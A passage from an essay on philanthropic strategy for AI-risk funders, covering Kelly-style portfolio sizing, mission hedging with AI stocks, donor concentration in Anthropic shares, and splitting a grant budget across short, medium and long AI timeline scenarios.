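Kelly's rule is the case η = 1. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe rate and have a volatility of 20%, the variance is 0.04 and the Kelly share in stocks is 0.05/0.04, or 125%. An investor with $100 million would borrow $25 million and put $125 million in stocks. At η = 2 the share is 62.5%, with the rest in bonds.

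| Curvature (η) | Share in stocks | Expected return above the safe rate | Growth rate above the safe rate | Loss if stocks suddenly fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250% | 12.5% | 0% | 75% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 125% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 4 | 31% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 9% |

A risk-neutral investor would borrow as much as lenders allowed. Large American foundations tend to keep roughly 70% of their money in stocks, which on these figures fits a curvature of about 1.8.

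The time horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A funder who expects advanced AI in 2027 and one who expects it in 2045 should hold the same share of stocks if they agree about markets and have the same η. Merton's result comes from the investor's utility function and holds equally over a month or thirty years. Investments come much closer than grants to meeting Kelly's conditions, but Samuelson's objection still applies to them, so a funder with η = 2 should hold half as much stock as a Kelly investor.

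The odds are less certain than the formula assumes. Even a hundred years of returns with 20% volatility leave a standard error of 2 percentage points on the estimated average return. If the estimated premium is 5%, the true one could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%, which would put the Kelly share between 25% and 225%.

### Mission hedging

In Merton's formula, a dollar is equally useful whatever happens in the world. But for a funder who works on AI risk, a dollar may do more good if AI advances quickly. Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value when AI advances quickly, such as shares in AI companies, so that the funder has more money when it is most needed. A climate charity could own oil shares for the same reason.

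Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that AI advances fast and a 75% chance that it advances slowly. An index fund turns $100 million into $105 million in both cases. A basket of AI stocks turns it into $140 million in the fast case and $90 million in the slow one, or $102.5 million on average. A funder who cared only about the expected amount of money would choose the index fund. But if a dollar does twice as much good in the fast case, the basket's expected value, measured in slow-case dollars, is 0.25 × 2 × 140 + 0.75 × 90 = $137.5 million, compared with $131.25 million for the index fund.

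The two options break even when a dollar does about 1.3 times as much good in the fast case as it does otherwise. If a dollar does only half as much good there, perhaps because there is no time to spend it well, the basket comes out behind, at 85 against about 92. These figures assume that good is proportional to money. For a funder with η = 1, moving the first few dollars into AI stocks is still worthwhile once the ratio reaches about 1.3, but moving the whole $100 million is worthwhile only once it reaches about 1.6, because each extra dollar in the fast case does less good than the last.

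One donor who studies investment questions built a fuller model of this choice, using data up to early 2022. The donor sells a little of a poorly chosen holding, such as shares in a former employer, and can buy either a diversified portfolio or AI stocks. Three questions decide which is better:

- How much does the value of a dollar change as AI progresses?
- How volatile is AI progress? Only surprises matter here, because investors cannot hedge against something they already expect.
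- How closely does the best available investment follow AI progress?

The modeller mostly assumed that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, but admitted having little basis for this. In an alternative version, the money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives and then stops mattering. No reasonable inputs to that version made hedging the better choice.

The modeller estimated volatility using several proxies for AI progress. Industry-wide revenue gave 18–20% a year, machine-learning benchmark scores about 15%, and changes in published timeline forecasts only 4–9%.

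The evidence on correlation was the most discouraging. Across industries, stock returns had a correlation of about 0.2 with revenue growth. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark progress, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The modeller doubted that even a carefully built hedge could achieve a correlation much above 0.4 or 0.5. The table shows the correlation that AI stocks would need to beat a portfolio of global stocks and bonds.

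| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| below 10% | no plausible figure is enough |

AI stocks did worse than a portfolio of stocks chosen for traits that have historically earned higher returns, even on optimistic assumptions. The modeller was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not shift more money into mission hedges.

This result depends heavily on borrowing. The model's global portfolio returns 5% with a volatility of 9%, and its AI stocks return 7% with a volatility of 25%. An investor who borrows at 2% to bring the global portfolio up to 25% volatility can expect about 10.3% a year, so AI stocks have to make up more than three percentage points before hedging gains anything. The modeller accepts that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge. Matching the volatility of AI stocks requires borrowing nearly two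 dollars for each dollar owned, which most charities are reluctant to do, so the 70% overstates the practical case against hedging.

The correlation figures are also old. In 2022 investors who wanted exposure to AI mostly had to buy companies like Google, for which AI was a small part of the business. They can now buy shares in Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026. Those shares should be a closer hedge, but a company's share price also depends on its rivals, costs and regulators. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes a day when the Nasdaq index rose about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic fell 1.4%. AI stocks also fell sharply in October, only weeks before Lifland and his colleagues published their much shorter timelines. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence, but a hedge would have lost money in those weeks as the danger seemed to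 grow.

### Betting that the market is wrong

Many people who recommend AI stocks to donors do so because they think the market underestimates AI and underprices its shares. That would be a good reason to buy them even if a dollar were equally useful in every scenario, so it isn't really an argument for hedging. In the 2022 model, whether AI stocks are underpriced matters more than anything else. On assumptions unfavourable to hedging, they need to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global portfolio.

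Supporters of AI-focused hedge funds expect far more than that. Some think 50–100% a year is reasonable, based on what such funds have earned. They also argue that AI, robotics, chips and the industries that supply them make up perhaps 3% of the world's capital today and would make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, so an investor who owned a slice of them would multiply their money about 30 times in a decade.

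The modeller replied that donors who want to extrapolate from history should use the long-run return on stocks, about 5% a year after inflation. If they instead have a specific view about what will do well, past returns are no evidence for it, because everyone else can see those returns and the price should already reflect them. Stocks that have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and outstanding mutual funds have tended to drift back to average. A short record is also very weak evidence, since five years of returns on an asset with 40% volatility, which is typical of a single large company, leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points on the average yearly return.

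The argument about the share of world capital doesn't have this problem, since it looks forward. But a 30-fold gain over ten years is about 40% a year, less than the range the argument is meant to support. The argument also assumes that the intelligence explosion comes within the decade and that today's shareholders keep their stake. Growing companies shrink that stake when they issue new shares to raise money. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares when it listed, about 5% of the company.

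A funder who accepts the reply can still have a specific view, as some investors do. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024, forecasts that Anthropic's revenue could be running at $420 billion to $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that analysts expect about $130 billion for that year, though this is a full-year total and the fund's figure is a year-end rate. If the fund is even roughly right, Anthropic's shares are cheap. But Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding, so the fund has a financial interest in its forecasts.

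The fund's history shows how a correct view can still lead to heavy losses if the bet is too large. It gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. By then it held about four dollars of stock for each dollar of its investors' capital, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site. At that ratio, a 17% fall in the stocks wipes out about two-thirds of the capital. When AI stocks fell in July, the banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares to a rival, Citadel, at a steep discount (Buchwald 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). Many of those shares rose by 20% or more on the day of the sale.

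Merton's formula helps gauge how large this bet was. If AI stocks have a volatility of 40%, their variance is 0.16, and holding four times one's capital in them is the Kelly stake only if they are expected to beat cash by 64 percentage points a year. If the true premium is 32 points, which would still be extraordinary, the fund was betting double Kelly and its long-run growth rate was no better than cash. At a premium of 10 points, the Kelly stake is 62.5% of capital, which requires no borrowing.

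A dollar invested in the fund at the start of 2025 was still worth about $5.50 at the end of September 2026, but a dollar invested at the end of June 2026 was worth only 35 cents. According to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*, Aschenbrenner has since told investors that he will accept volatility but will never again accept a risk to the fund's existence. The same rule makes sense for charities, since a grantee can't wait for the market to recover.

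### Donors who already own the AI companies

Much of the money that might go to AI safety is already in AI stocks. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, about half its employees take part in a share donation scheme, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that all this was worth $156 billion at $95 a share. On that estimate, the total fell from about $189 billion to about $121 billion between 19 and 25 November, as the shares went from a high of $115.10 to a low of $73.85. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledges are not binding.

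Much of this money will go to other causes, but the established AI safety donors are also exposed to a fall in AI stocks. *AI stocks could crash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the remaining Meta shares of Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other donors' stakes in Anthropic. It compares the risk to the 2022 cryptocurrency crash, which cost the field much of its funding. Individual donors can be inconsistent about risk. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 post on the same forum, describes AI company shareholders who give only to charities with the most rigorous evidence but keep all their wealth in a single stock.

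These donors will all have more to give when AI stocks boom, leaving fewer good projects unfunded, and less when the stocks crash. An extra dollar will therefore do more good after a crash than after a boom, so a funder whose money is outside AI stocks should usually keep it there.

For example, suppose AI safety donors together have $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI stocks, and those stocks have a 10-point premium and 40% volatility. The Kelly share is 62.5%, and at η = 2 it is 31%. If the funder with $100 million applied the Kelly share to their own account, they would buy $62.5 million of AI stock and push the group's share further above 62.5%. If they applied it to the whole $10 billion, they would buy none. Buying more AI stock would be worthwhile only if η were below about 0.8 or the premium were higher than assumed.

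The same reasoning weakens the case for mission hedging. If AI companies do well, AI safety donors as a group will be rich, whether or not anyone planned it as a hedge. An Anthropic employee who intends to give shares away has a good reason to sell them early and buy assets whose value does not depend on the company.

However, a dollar might be worth more or less when Anthropic in particular is ahead. A leading Anthropic might do safety work that donors would otherwise have paid for, which would make outside money less useful. It might also give outside researchers better access to the most capable models, which would make outside money more useful. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, and the concentration of donors' wealth seems more important.

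### Money that arrives too late

A hedge against short timelines has to pay out early enough for the funder to use the money. Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most can sell only through plans that set the number of shares, price and date in advance, often with a 60-day wait. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until 18 November 2027 to sell most of their shares, six weeks before the short scenario ends.

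After selling, many employees will give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no deadline for passing the money on, and Anthropic has not announced a timetable for its own charitable fund. Grantees then have to hire people. A research group that gets its money in June 2027 and needs four months to recruit would have three months left before AI research is fully automated in the short scenario. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

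If AI stocks held as a hedge against the short scenario multiply in value by m, the funder has to be able to spend more than 1/m of the proceeds well. Otherwise, it would have been better to spend the original sum at the start. A funder whose shares triple by late 2027 must find good uses for more than a third of the money in the time remaining.

Share prices also have to rise before the breakthrough does its damage. If AI companies' revenue climbs steeply for a year or two first, investors will notice and the hedge will pay out in time. If progress inside the companies jumps suddenly, the shares may soar only when it is too late for the money to change much.

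However, money might be easier to spend quickly in the short scenario than now, because AI systems could do much of the research. A funder could rent computing power instead of recruiting people, and turn a billion dollars into safety research within weeks. Some donors already think this will be the best use of large sums. But AI companies will want the same chips, and nobody knows whether outside funders will be able to buy enough computing power, get access to the best models or direct the work well. Until someone shows that this is possible, a funder who takes the short scenario seriously has more reason to pay for governance work that can start next month than to buy AI stocks and wait.

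## Dividing a budget across timeline scenarios

Suppose the funder with $100 million gives it all away in one round of grants. Only one of the three scenarios will happen, and the funder has to choose how much to allocate to each before finding out which. This is the horse race again, without the repeated rounds or reinvested winnings. The funder needs a credence for each scenario, an estimate of how quickly returns diminish, and a number for how much is at stake in each scenario.

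That last number, the stakes weight, compares how much good the same proportional increase in funding would do in each scenario if that scenario turned out to be real. A weight of 2 for the short scenario and 1 for the medium means doubling funding for short-timeline work does twice as much good if the date is 2027 as doubling funding for medium-timeline work does if the date is 2035. A funder might believe this because the danger is greater when AI advances suddenly.

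### The formula

Write p(s) for the credence in scenario s, v(s) for its stakes weight and a(s) for the money aimed at it. The expected good is

Σ p(s)·v(s)·u(a(s))

where u is the value function, which for now has the same shape in every scenario. To find the best split, the funder can start anywhere and move one dollar at a time. If a dollar would do more expected good in the short scenario than in the long one, it should move to the short one. The funder stops when the last dollar does the same expected good everywhere.

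If value is logarithmic in spending, an extra dollar on top of the a(s) allocated to scenario s is worth 1/a(s), before weighting by the scenario's credence p(s) and stakes v(s). The best split makes p(s)·v(s)/a(s) equal across scenarios, so each scenario's share of the budget is proportional to its credence times its stakes weight.

If three timeline scenarios have credences of 25%, 45% and 30% and stakes weights of 2, 1 and 1, the products are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. These add up to 1.25, so the scenarios get 40%, 36% and 24% of the budget. Dividing each product by its percentage share gives 0.0125 in every case, so moving money between scenarios gains nothing.

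For any other curvature η above zero, an extra dollar is worth 1/a(s)^η, and the same reasoning gives

a(s) ∝ (p(s)·v(s))^(1/η)

| Curvature (η) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The exponent 1/η widens the differences between scenarios when η is below 1 and narrows them when η is above 1. The short scenario's product is 1.67 times the long one's, so the short scenario gets 1.67 times as much money at η = 1, 2.8 times at η = 0.5, and 7.7 times at η = 0.25. As η rises towards infinity, the split approaches equal thirds.

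At η = 0 the whole budget goes to the scenario with the largest product, and the short scenario's 0.50 is not much larger than the medium scenario's 0.45. If the funder moved three points of credence from the short scenario to the medium one, the products would be 0.44 and 0.48, and all $100 million would switch to the medium scenario. The logarithmic funder's split would change from 40/36/24 to 36/39/25.

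Most of the splits in the table perform similarly. For a funder with η = 0.5, using the logarithmic split instead of the right one is like losing 1% of the budget. For a logarithmic funder, ignoring the stakes weights and splitting by credence alone is like losing 5%, and splitting the money into equal thirds is like losing 2%. Giving a scenario far too little is much worse. For the logarithmic funder, a 10/55/35 split is like losing 27% of the budget, and putting everything on one scenario is worse than losing any share short of the whole budget, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

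That last result comes from treating the first dollar in each scenario as infinitely valuable, which is unrealistic. The same assumption gives every scenario some money, however unlikely it is. At η = 2, a fourth scenario with a credence of 1% would get about 5% of the money.

The allocation also depends on the number of scenarios, unless value is logarithmic. Suppose a funder splits the medium scenario into 2028–31 and 2032–35, with 22.5% probability on each. At η = 1 the two halves together still get 36% of the budget. At η = 2 their share rises from 35% to 43%, and at η = 0.5 it falls from 37% to 23%. The split changes nothing about the world, so a funder whose value isn't logarithmic has to choose the scenarios with some care. Each should cover roughly the range of dates over which the same grants would be useful.

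### Why a dollar's productivity drops out

Work aimed at 2027 has to be rushed, so each dollar may buy less of it. This does not change the share of the budget that a logarithmic funder gives to the short-timeline scenario.

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, solved the general problem for a gambler who spends all her money on a horse race. In the notation used here, her best bet on each horse is proportional to

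p(s)^(1/η) · α(s)^((1−η)/η)

where α(s) is the payout per dollar. For a funder, α(s) becomes the amount of useful work that a dollar buys in scenario s, and the stakes weight multiplies p(s). At η = 1 the exponent on α(s) is zero, which is why Kelly's gambler could ignore the odds.

The table shows what happens if a dollar buys half as much work in the short scenario as in the other two. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

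| Curvature (η) | Split if a dollar buys equal work everywhere | Split if it buys half as much in the short scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/0/0 | 0/100/0 |
| 0.25 | 56/37/7 | 14/72/14 |
| 0.5 | 46/37/17 | 30/49/22 |
| 1 | 40/36/24 | 40/36/24 |
| 2 | 37/35/28 | 45/30/25 |

If money becomes half as productive in the short scenario, each extra dollar spent there buys half as much work. But the same spending also produces half as much work in total, which makes each extra unit of work more valuable. With logarithmic value (η = 1), each extra unit is worth exactly twice as much, so the two effects cancel and the split doesn't change. Below η = 1 the first effect is larger, and the funder moves money away from the short scenario. Above η = 1 the second is larger, and the funder spends more there to make up for the lower productivity.

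The stakes weight doesn't cancel because it measures how much each doubling of work is worth, not how much work a dollar buys. A scenario where doublings matter twice as much should get more money, whatever the prices are.

Ord argues for slow projects from his experience of co-founding Giving What We Can in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. If such growth is typical of long-timeline work, a dollar aimed at 2045 buys much more than a dollar aimed at 2027. A funder with η = 0.5 should therefore move money to the long scenario. A logarithmic funder should leave the long scenario's share at 24%, because productivity doesn't affect its split between scenarios, but should still use productivity to choose grants within each scenario and make sure that the 24% goes to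 projects that grow.

Forethought's point that it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry could mean two things. If every rushed dollar buys less, the logarithmic funder can ignore the loss when dividing the budget. If money above some amount buys nothing, the funder should give the short scenario that amount and divide the rest among the other scenarios in the usual proportions. With a limit of $20 million, the split would be 20/48/32.

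### An early version of the calculation

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) addresses a version of this problem, comparing safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He assumed roughly logarithmic returns because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was. If the difficulty could lie anywhere over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it.

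Under that assumption, the value of a little extra work on a scenario is its probability times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by the total work it will ever receive. Cotton-Barratt collected colleagues' guesses of how the soon and later scenarios compare on each factor. At the median, the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, work on it was 1.5 times as relevant because people see the near future more clearly, and it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Together, these ratios make extra work on the soon scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

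The answer was sensitive to the model and its inputs. In a second model, work done today attracts proportionally more work later, which favours the more distant scenario. The later work came out about one and a half times as valuable in that model. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the result depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

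His formula agrees with the split above. If a single funder paid for all the work, the relevance factor would cancel, since it would raise the value of an extra dollar and the total useful work in the same proportion. It remains in his model because most of the money comes from other people, much of it later. The larger change is in the probabilities. He counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", which covers both the short and medium scenarios here. The funder's credences make that period 2.3 times as likely as later, about ten times his median ratio.

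Cotton-Barratt then proposed a larger project, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. The abstract, which the Future of Life Institute published, describes a model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work that accounts for uncertainty over scenarios and for diminishing returns. The project would use historical predictions about what would help with coming challenges to estimate how near-sighted people are, and take the remaining numbers from existing forecasts and experts. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gives the recommended grant as $119,670 and reports that after a workshop in Oxford, Cotton-Barratt came to think the model should also separate futures in which one actor with advanced AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else from those in which nobody does.

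### Where the stakes weights come from

Forethought's leverage includes every factor except the scenario's probability. It therefore combines the stakes weight with productivity, and only part of it belongs in the logarithmic split.

For work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover, the stakes weight has two parts. One is how far a doubling of funding would cut the risk. The other is how good the future would be without a takeover, which is what Forethought estimated when it put the medium scenario 30–50% above the short one. Its two estimators, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, each gave the chance that the world would clear four hurdles:

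- No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, wrecks the future.
- Enough of the people who end up with power have good enough values to start from.
- Those people don't lock in their views too early or fail to strike good bargains with people who disagree.

Multiplying the four chances gives a rough score for each scenario.

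| Estimator | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's scores are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he gives the third hurdle a 14–20% chance and Taylor gives it 55–65%. For a funder dividing a budget, only the ratios between scenarios matter, and the two sets of ratios are closer than the scores. Both score the medium scenario highest, 55–90% above the long one. The long scenario does badly mostly because China is more likely to lead by then. Taylor put the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three scenarios, and thought extreme concentration of power about 50% likely if China gained one.

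The 90% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error. The four probabilities Taylor lists for the long scenario multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would make the medium future about 75% better than the long one.

Averaging the published ratios gives weights of 1, 1.4 and 0.82. Multiplying these by the credences gives 0.25, 0.63 and 0.246, so the logarithmic split is about 22/56/22. Correcting the slip moves less than one percentage point of the budget. The medium scenario gets more than half the money because it is the most likely and has the most to protect. The short scenario's share falls from 40% to 22%.

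These weights leave out the first part of the stakes. They are right only if doubling the funding would cut the risk of takeover by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, which is unlikely. Forethought thinks the risk is higher when AI arrives sooner and takes off faster. If doubling the funding cut the risk by twice as many percentage points in the short scenario as in the others, the weights would be 2, 1.4 and 0.82, and the split would be 36/46/18. The short scenario would need a weight of about 2.5 to get the same share as the medium one.

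A higher risk doesn't always mean that money does more to reduce it. In a blog post weighing the arguments for each kind of timeline, Oscar Delaney mentions a model in which success follows an S-shaped curve. If each doubling of funding multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by the same factor, the gain in probability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the risk of takeover. Money therefore does the most good when the risk is close to 50%, and little when takeover is very unlikely or almost certain.

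A funder who puts the risk of takeover at 50% in the short scenario, 20% in the medium and 10% in the long has P(1 − P) values of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. Multiplying these by Forethought's weights and the credences gives a budget split of 34/54/12. A more pessimistic funder, who puts the risks at 95%, 60% and 30%, gets 6/70/24. Both funders consider the short scenario the most dangerous, but the pessimist gives it much less because extra money is unlikely to prevent takeover there.

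Stakes weights also depend on the grant's purpose. Some work, such as preventing coups that use AI, aims to improve the future if humanity keeps control. Its stakes weight rises with the chance of that, which favours later dates. Forethought couldn't tell whether such work would achieve more or less on longer timelines, and tentatively recommends focusing on dates around 2045. If the work achieves the same amount in each scenario, the logarithmic split with the first funder's risks would put more than a third of this money on the long scenario, compared with 12% of the money for preventing takeover. A funder with both aims should therefore work out a separate split for each.

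Several other considerations in the debate over leverage have no place in the weights of 1, 1.4 and 0.82:

- The people who work on AI safety now have close ties to the leading AI companies. They would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese company.
- Planning is easier for a world that resembles the present one.
- Slower progress could give safety researchers a long period in which they can hire AI systems that work at a human level and remain under control.
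- Other funders will spend very different amounts in each scenario.

The second and third are mostly about how much a dollar buys, so a logarithmic funder can leave them out. The first is harder to classify. If good contacts make each dollar accomplish more, they also count as productivity. But if no spending can influence a Chinese project, even doubling the money would do little, and the long scenario should get a lower weight.

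In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines are slightly stronger, and suggests aiming at the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is around the end of 2028 on the credences used here. Ord similarly recommends that governments, academics and civil society shift towards short timelines by "somewhat more" than the probabilities justify, which amounts to a stakes weight above 1. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk have moved from hedging to betting on an early date.

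These disagreements change the split far more than curvature does. In the first table, the short scenario's share ranges from 37% to 46% for η between 0.5 and 2. With the same credences and logarithmic value, its share is 6% under the pessimist's stakes weights and 40% under weights of 2, 1 and 1.

### Grants that work in several scenarios

So far, we have assumed that each grant is useful in only one scenario. But a mediocre grant that is useful in several can beat a set of excellent grants that are each useful in only one.

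In the simplest case, a funder has 70% credence in short timelines and 30% in long ones, and weights the stakes in both equally. The funder can buy a specialist grant, which works in only one scenario, or a robust grant, which works in both but is 60% as effective as the matching specialist grant. A linear funder puts all the money into the short-timelines specialist grant, because its expected result per dollar is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the robust grant and 0.30 for the long-timelines specialist grant.

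A logarithmic funder who could buy only specialists would split the money 70/30. With the robust grant on offer, the best split is 75% on the robust grant, 25% on the short specialist and nothing on the long one. To see why, count the work that each scenario receives from a budget of $100 million:

| Portfolio | Work in the short scenario | Work in the long scenario | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
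| $70 million short specialist, $30 million long specialist | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| $75 million robust, $25 million short specialist | 70 | 45 | 62.5 |
| $100 million short specialist | 100 | 0 | 70 |

The second portfolio does as well as the first if AI comes soon and 50% better if it comes late. The robust grant is better because a dollar spent on it achieves as much as 60 cents spent on each of the two specialist grants, which is $1.20 in total.

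The robust grant also makes long-timeline work cheaper. Each dollar of it replaces 60 cents of short-timeline work, so the funder in effect pays 40 cents for 60 cents' worth of long-timeline work, or about 67 cents per dollar's worth. The logarithmic funder spends 30% of the budget on the long scenario whatever the price, because productivity cancels out of the optimal split. At this price, $30 million buys $45 million worth of long-timeline work.

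The linear funder gets the most expected work, 70 units against 62.5, and has nothing to show for it 30% of the time.

If the robust grant's effectiveness in this example is e, the logarithmic funder puts 0.3/(1 − e) of the budget into it when e is between 50% and 70%. Below 50%, the robust grant gets nothing, because the two specialists together can match its results for less money. Above 70%, it gets the whole budget. The linear funder also switches to the robust grant at 70%, because above that point the grant's expected result exceeds the short specialist's 0.70.

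The results agree at 70% because curvature doesn't affect the choice when all the money goes to a grant that is equally effective in every scenario. Each scenario then receives the same amount of work, so extra work is worth the same in each, apart from the credences and stakes weights. Whatever their attitude to risk, funders should therefore buy only the robust grant once its effectiveness exceeds the largest share that any scenario would get in the logarithmic split.

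In the running example, that share is the short scenario's 40%. With three scenarios, the robust grant can beat a mix of specialists once it is a third as effective as each of them. So the funder's attitude to risk matters only for robust grants between about 33% and 40% as effective as the specialists. A funder who finds a grant half as good as the best specialist in every scenario doesn't need to choose a value of η.

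Grants like that are hard to find. Delaney gives US government policy as an example of work that matters on nearly all timelines, but he thinks Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. More often, a grant suits one scenario and has some use in the others. One reader who replied to Ord expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to shorter ones. That reader gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under two and a half years.

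Even modest transfer in one direction has a large effect. In the example of three scenarios with weights of 2, 1 and 1, if short-timeline grants are 20% as effective as specialist grants in the medium and long scenarios, the best logarithmic split of the grants goes from 40/36/24 to 67/23/11, with some rounding. The medium and long scenarios still receive 36 and 24 units of work, because short-timeline grants supply some of it. Each dollar for the short scenario brings 40 cents of benefits to the other two, so its net price is 60 cents, and the same $40 million buys $67 million of short-timeline grants.

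The conclusion depends on the illustrative 20% figure. Governance work inside today's AI companies could be worth very little in a long scenario where those companies no longer lead. If long-timeline grants had similar side benefits in the short scenario, the shift would be much smaller. A funder can ask each applicant what the work would be worth if the timeline estimate were wrong by a decade, and the answers matter more than a precise value for curvature.

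### Spreading the money over time

Most funders don't give everything away at once, and the rule for dividing money between scenarios can also set a schedule for giving. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) built a simple model to work out how much of his own money to donate each year before the singularity, by which he means the point after which his money no longer matters.

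If the funder knew the date of the singularity, he would give an equal amount every year, because early donations can have compounding effects, later ones benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more. He would give 20% of the money a year if the singularity were five years away, and 10% a year if it were ten.

Under the model, a funder who doesn't know whether he has five years or ten gives each date a share of the budget equal to his credence in it. If the two dates are equally likely, he spends half the money evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten. That comes to 15% of the original budget a year for the first five years and, if the five-year date proves wrong, 5% a year for the next five. This is the logarithmic rule with equal stakes weights. If money were twice as important in the five-year case, he would put two-thirds of it on the five-year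 plan and spend about 17% a year, then 3%.

The full model in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* replaces the two dates with a continuous forecast whose median is seven years away. Dickens tried two shapes for the forecast, and under both the best plan was to give about 20% of the budget in the first year and less each year after. He leaves out investment returns, which he assumes are about 5% a year after inflation and too small to change the answer much. He recommends recalculating before every donation, because each year without a singularity changes the forecast.

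The match with the logarithmic rule isn't exact, because a donation in the first five years is a robust grant, useful whichever date is right. Some of the money that the model assigns to the ten-year plan therefore also helps in the five-year scenario. A donor whose yearly giving had logarithmic value would spend each year in proportion to the chance that the singularity hasn't happened yet, which gives 13.3% a year for five years and then 6.7%. A donor who cared only about the logarithm of the total given before the singularity would give everything immediately. Dickens's 15% and 5% lie between the two, which seems reasonable for someone who is unsure how much spreading the money out helps.

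In the running example, his method spends the short scenario's $40 million during 2027, the medium scenario's $36 million over the nine years to 2035, and the long scenario's $24 million over the nineteen years to 2045. The funder would give about $45 million in 2027, then $5.3 million a year through 2035 and $1.3 million a year after that. By the end of 2029, the funder would have spent 56% of the money, compared with 45% under equal stakes weights.

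*Contra MacAskill on saving money*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. The post argues for 30–50%. Dickens's method cannot produce a figure as low as 5%, whatever credences a funder assigns to the three scenarios, because even a funder certain of the 2045 scenario would give away three of nineteen equal instalments, or 16%, by the end of 2029.

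The 5% comes from a different belief, that money will do far more good during the intelligence explosion, when it can hire AI systems that fully replace human workers, than before it. MacAskill would still make some grants now, especially ones that let a donor give more, and give better, then. The post replies that organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors who have only given away small sums rarely succeed in giving away huge ones. It also objects that if donors are handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve the problem, people have already lost much of their influence over it.

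## How close to risk-neutral an altruistic funder should be

So far the funder has simply picked a value for the curvature η. At η = 0 the whole $100 million goes to one scenario, and at η = 2 the split among the three scenarios is fairly close to even. Estimates of η for philanthropy range from below 0.4 to above 3, and some donors have talked as if it were zero.

### The case for bolder bets

In April 2022, Robert Wiblin interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin explained Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk with two choices. Someone choosing between $1 million to keep and a 10% chance of $15 million should take the sure million, because the larger sum would make them barely happier. Someone choosing between $1 billion to donate and a 10% chance of $15 billion should gamble, because the gamble yields $1.5 billion on average.

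Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk aversion* argues that altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money, because people run out of useful things to buy for themselves long before they run out of other people to help. That can mean choosing risky careers or taking unusual financial risks to raise an expected donation. Paul Christiano and Brian Tomasik, who both wrote early essays on how altruists should invest, treated a curvature below 1 as reasonable.

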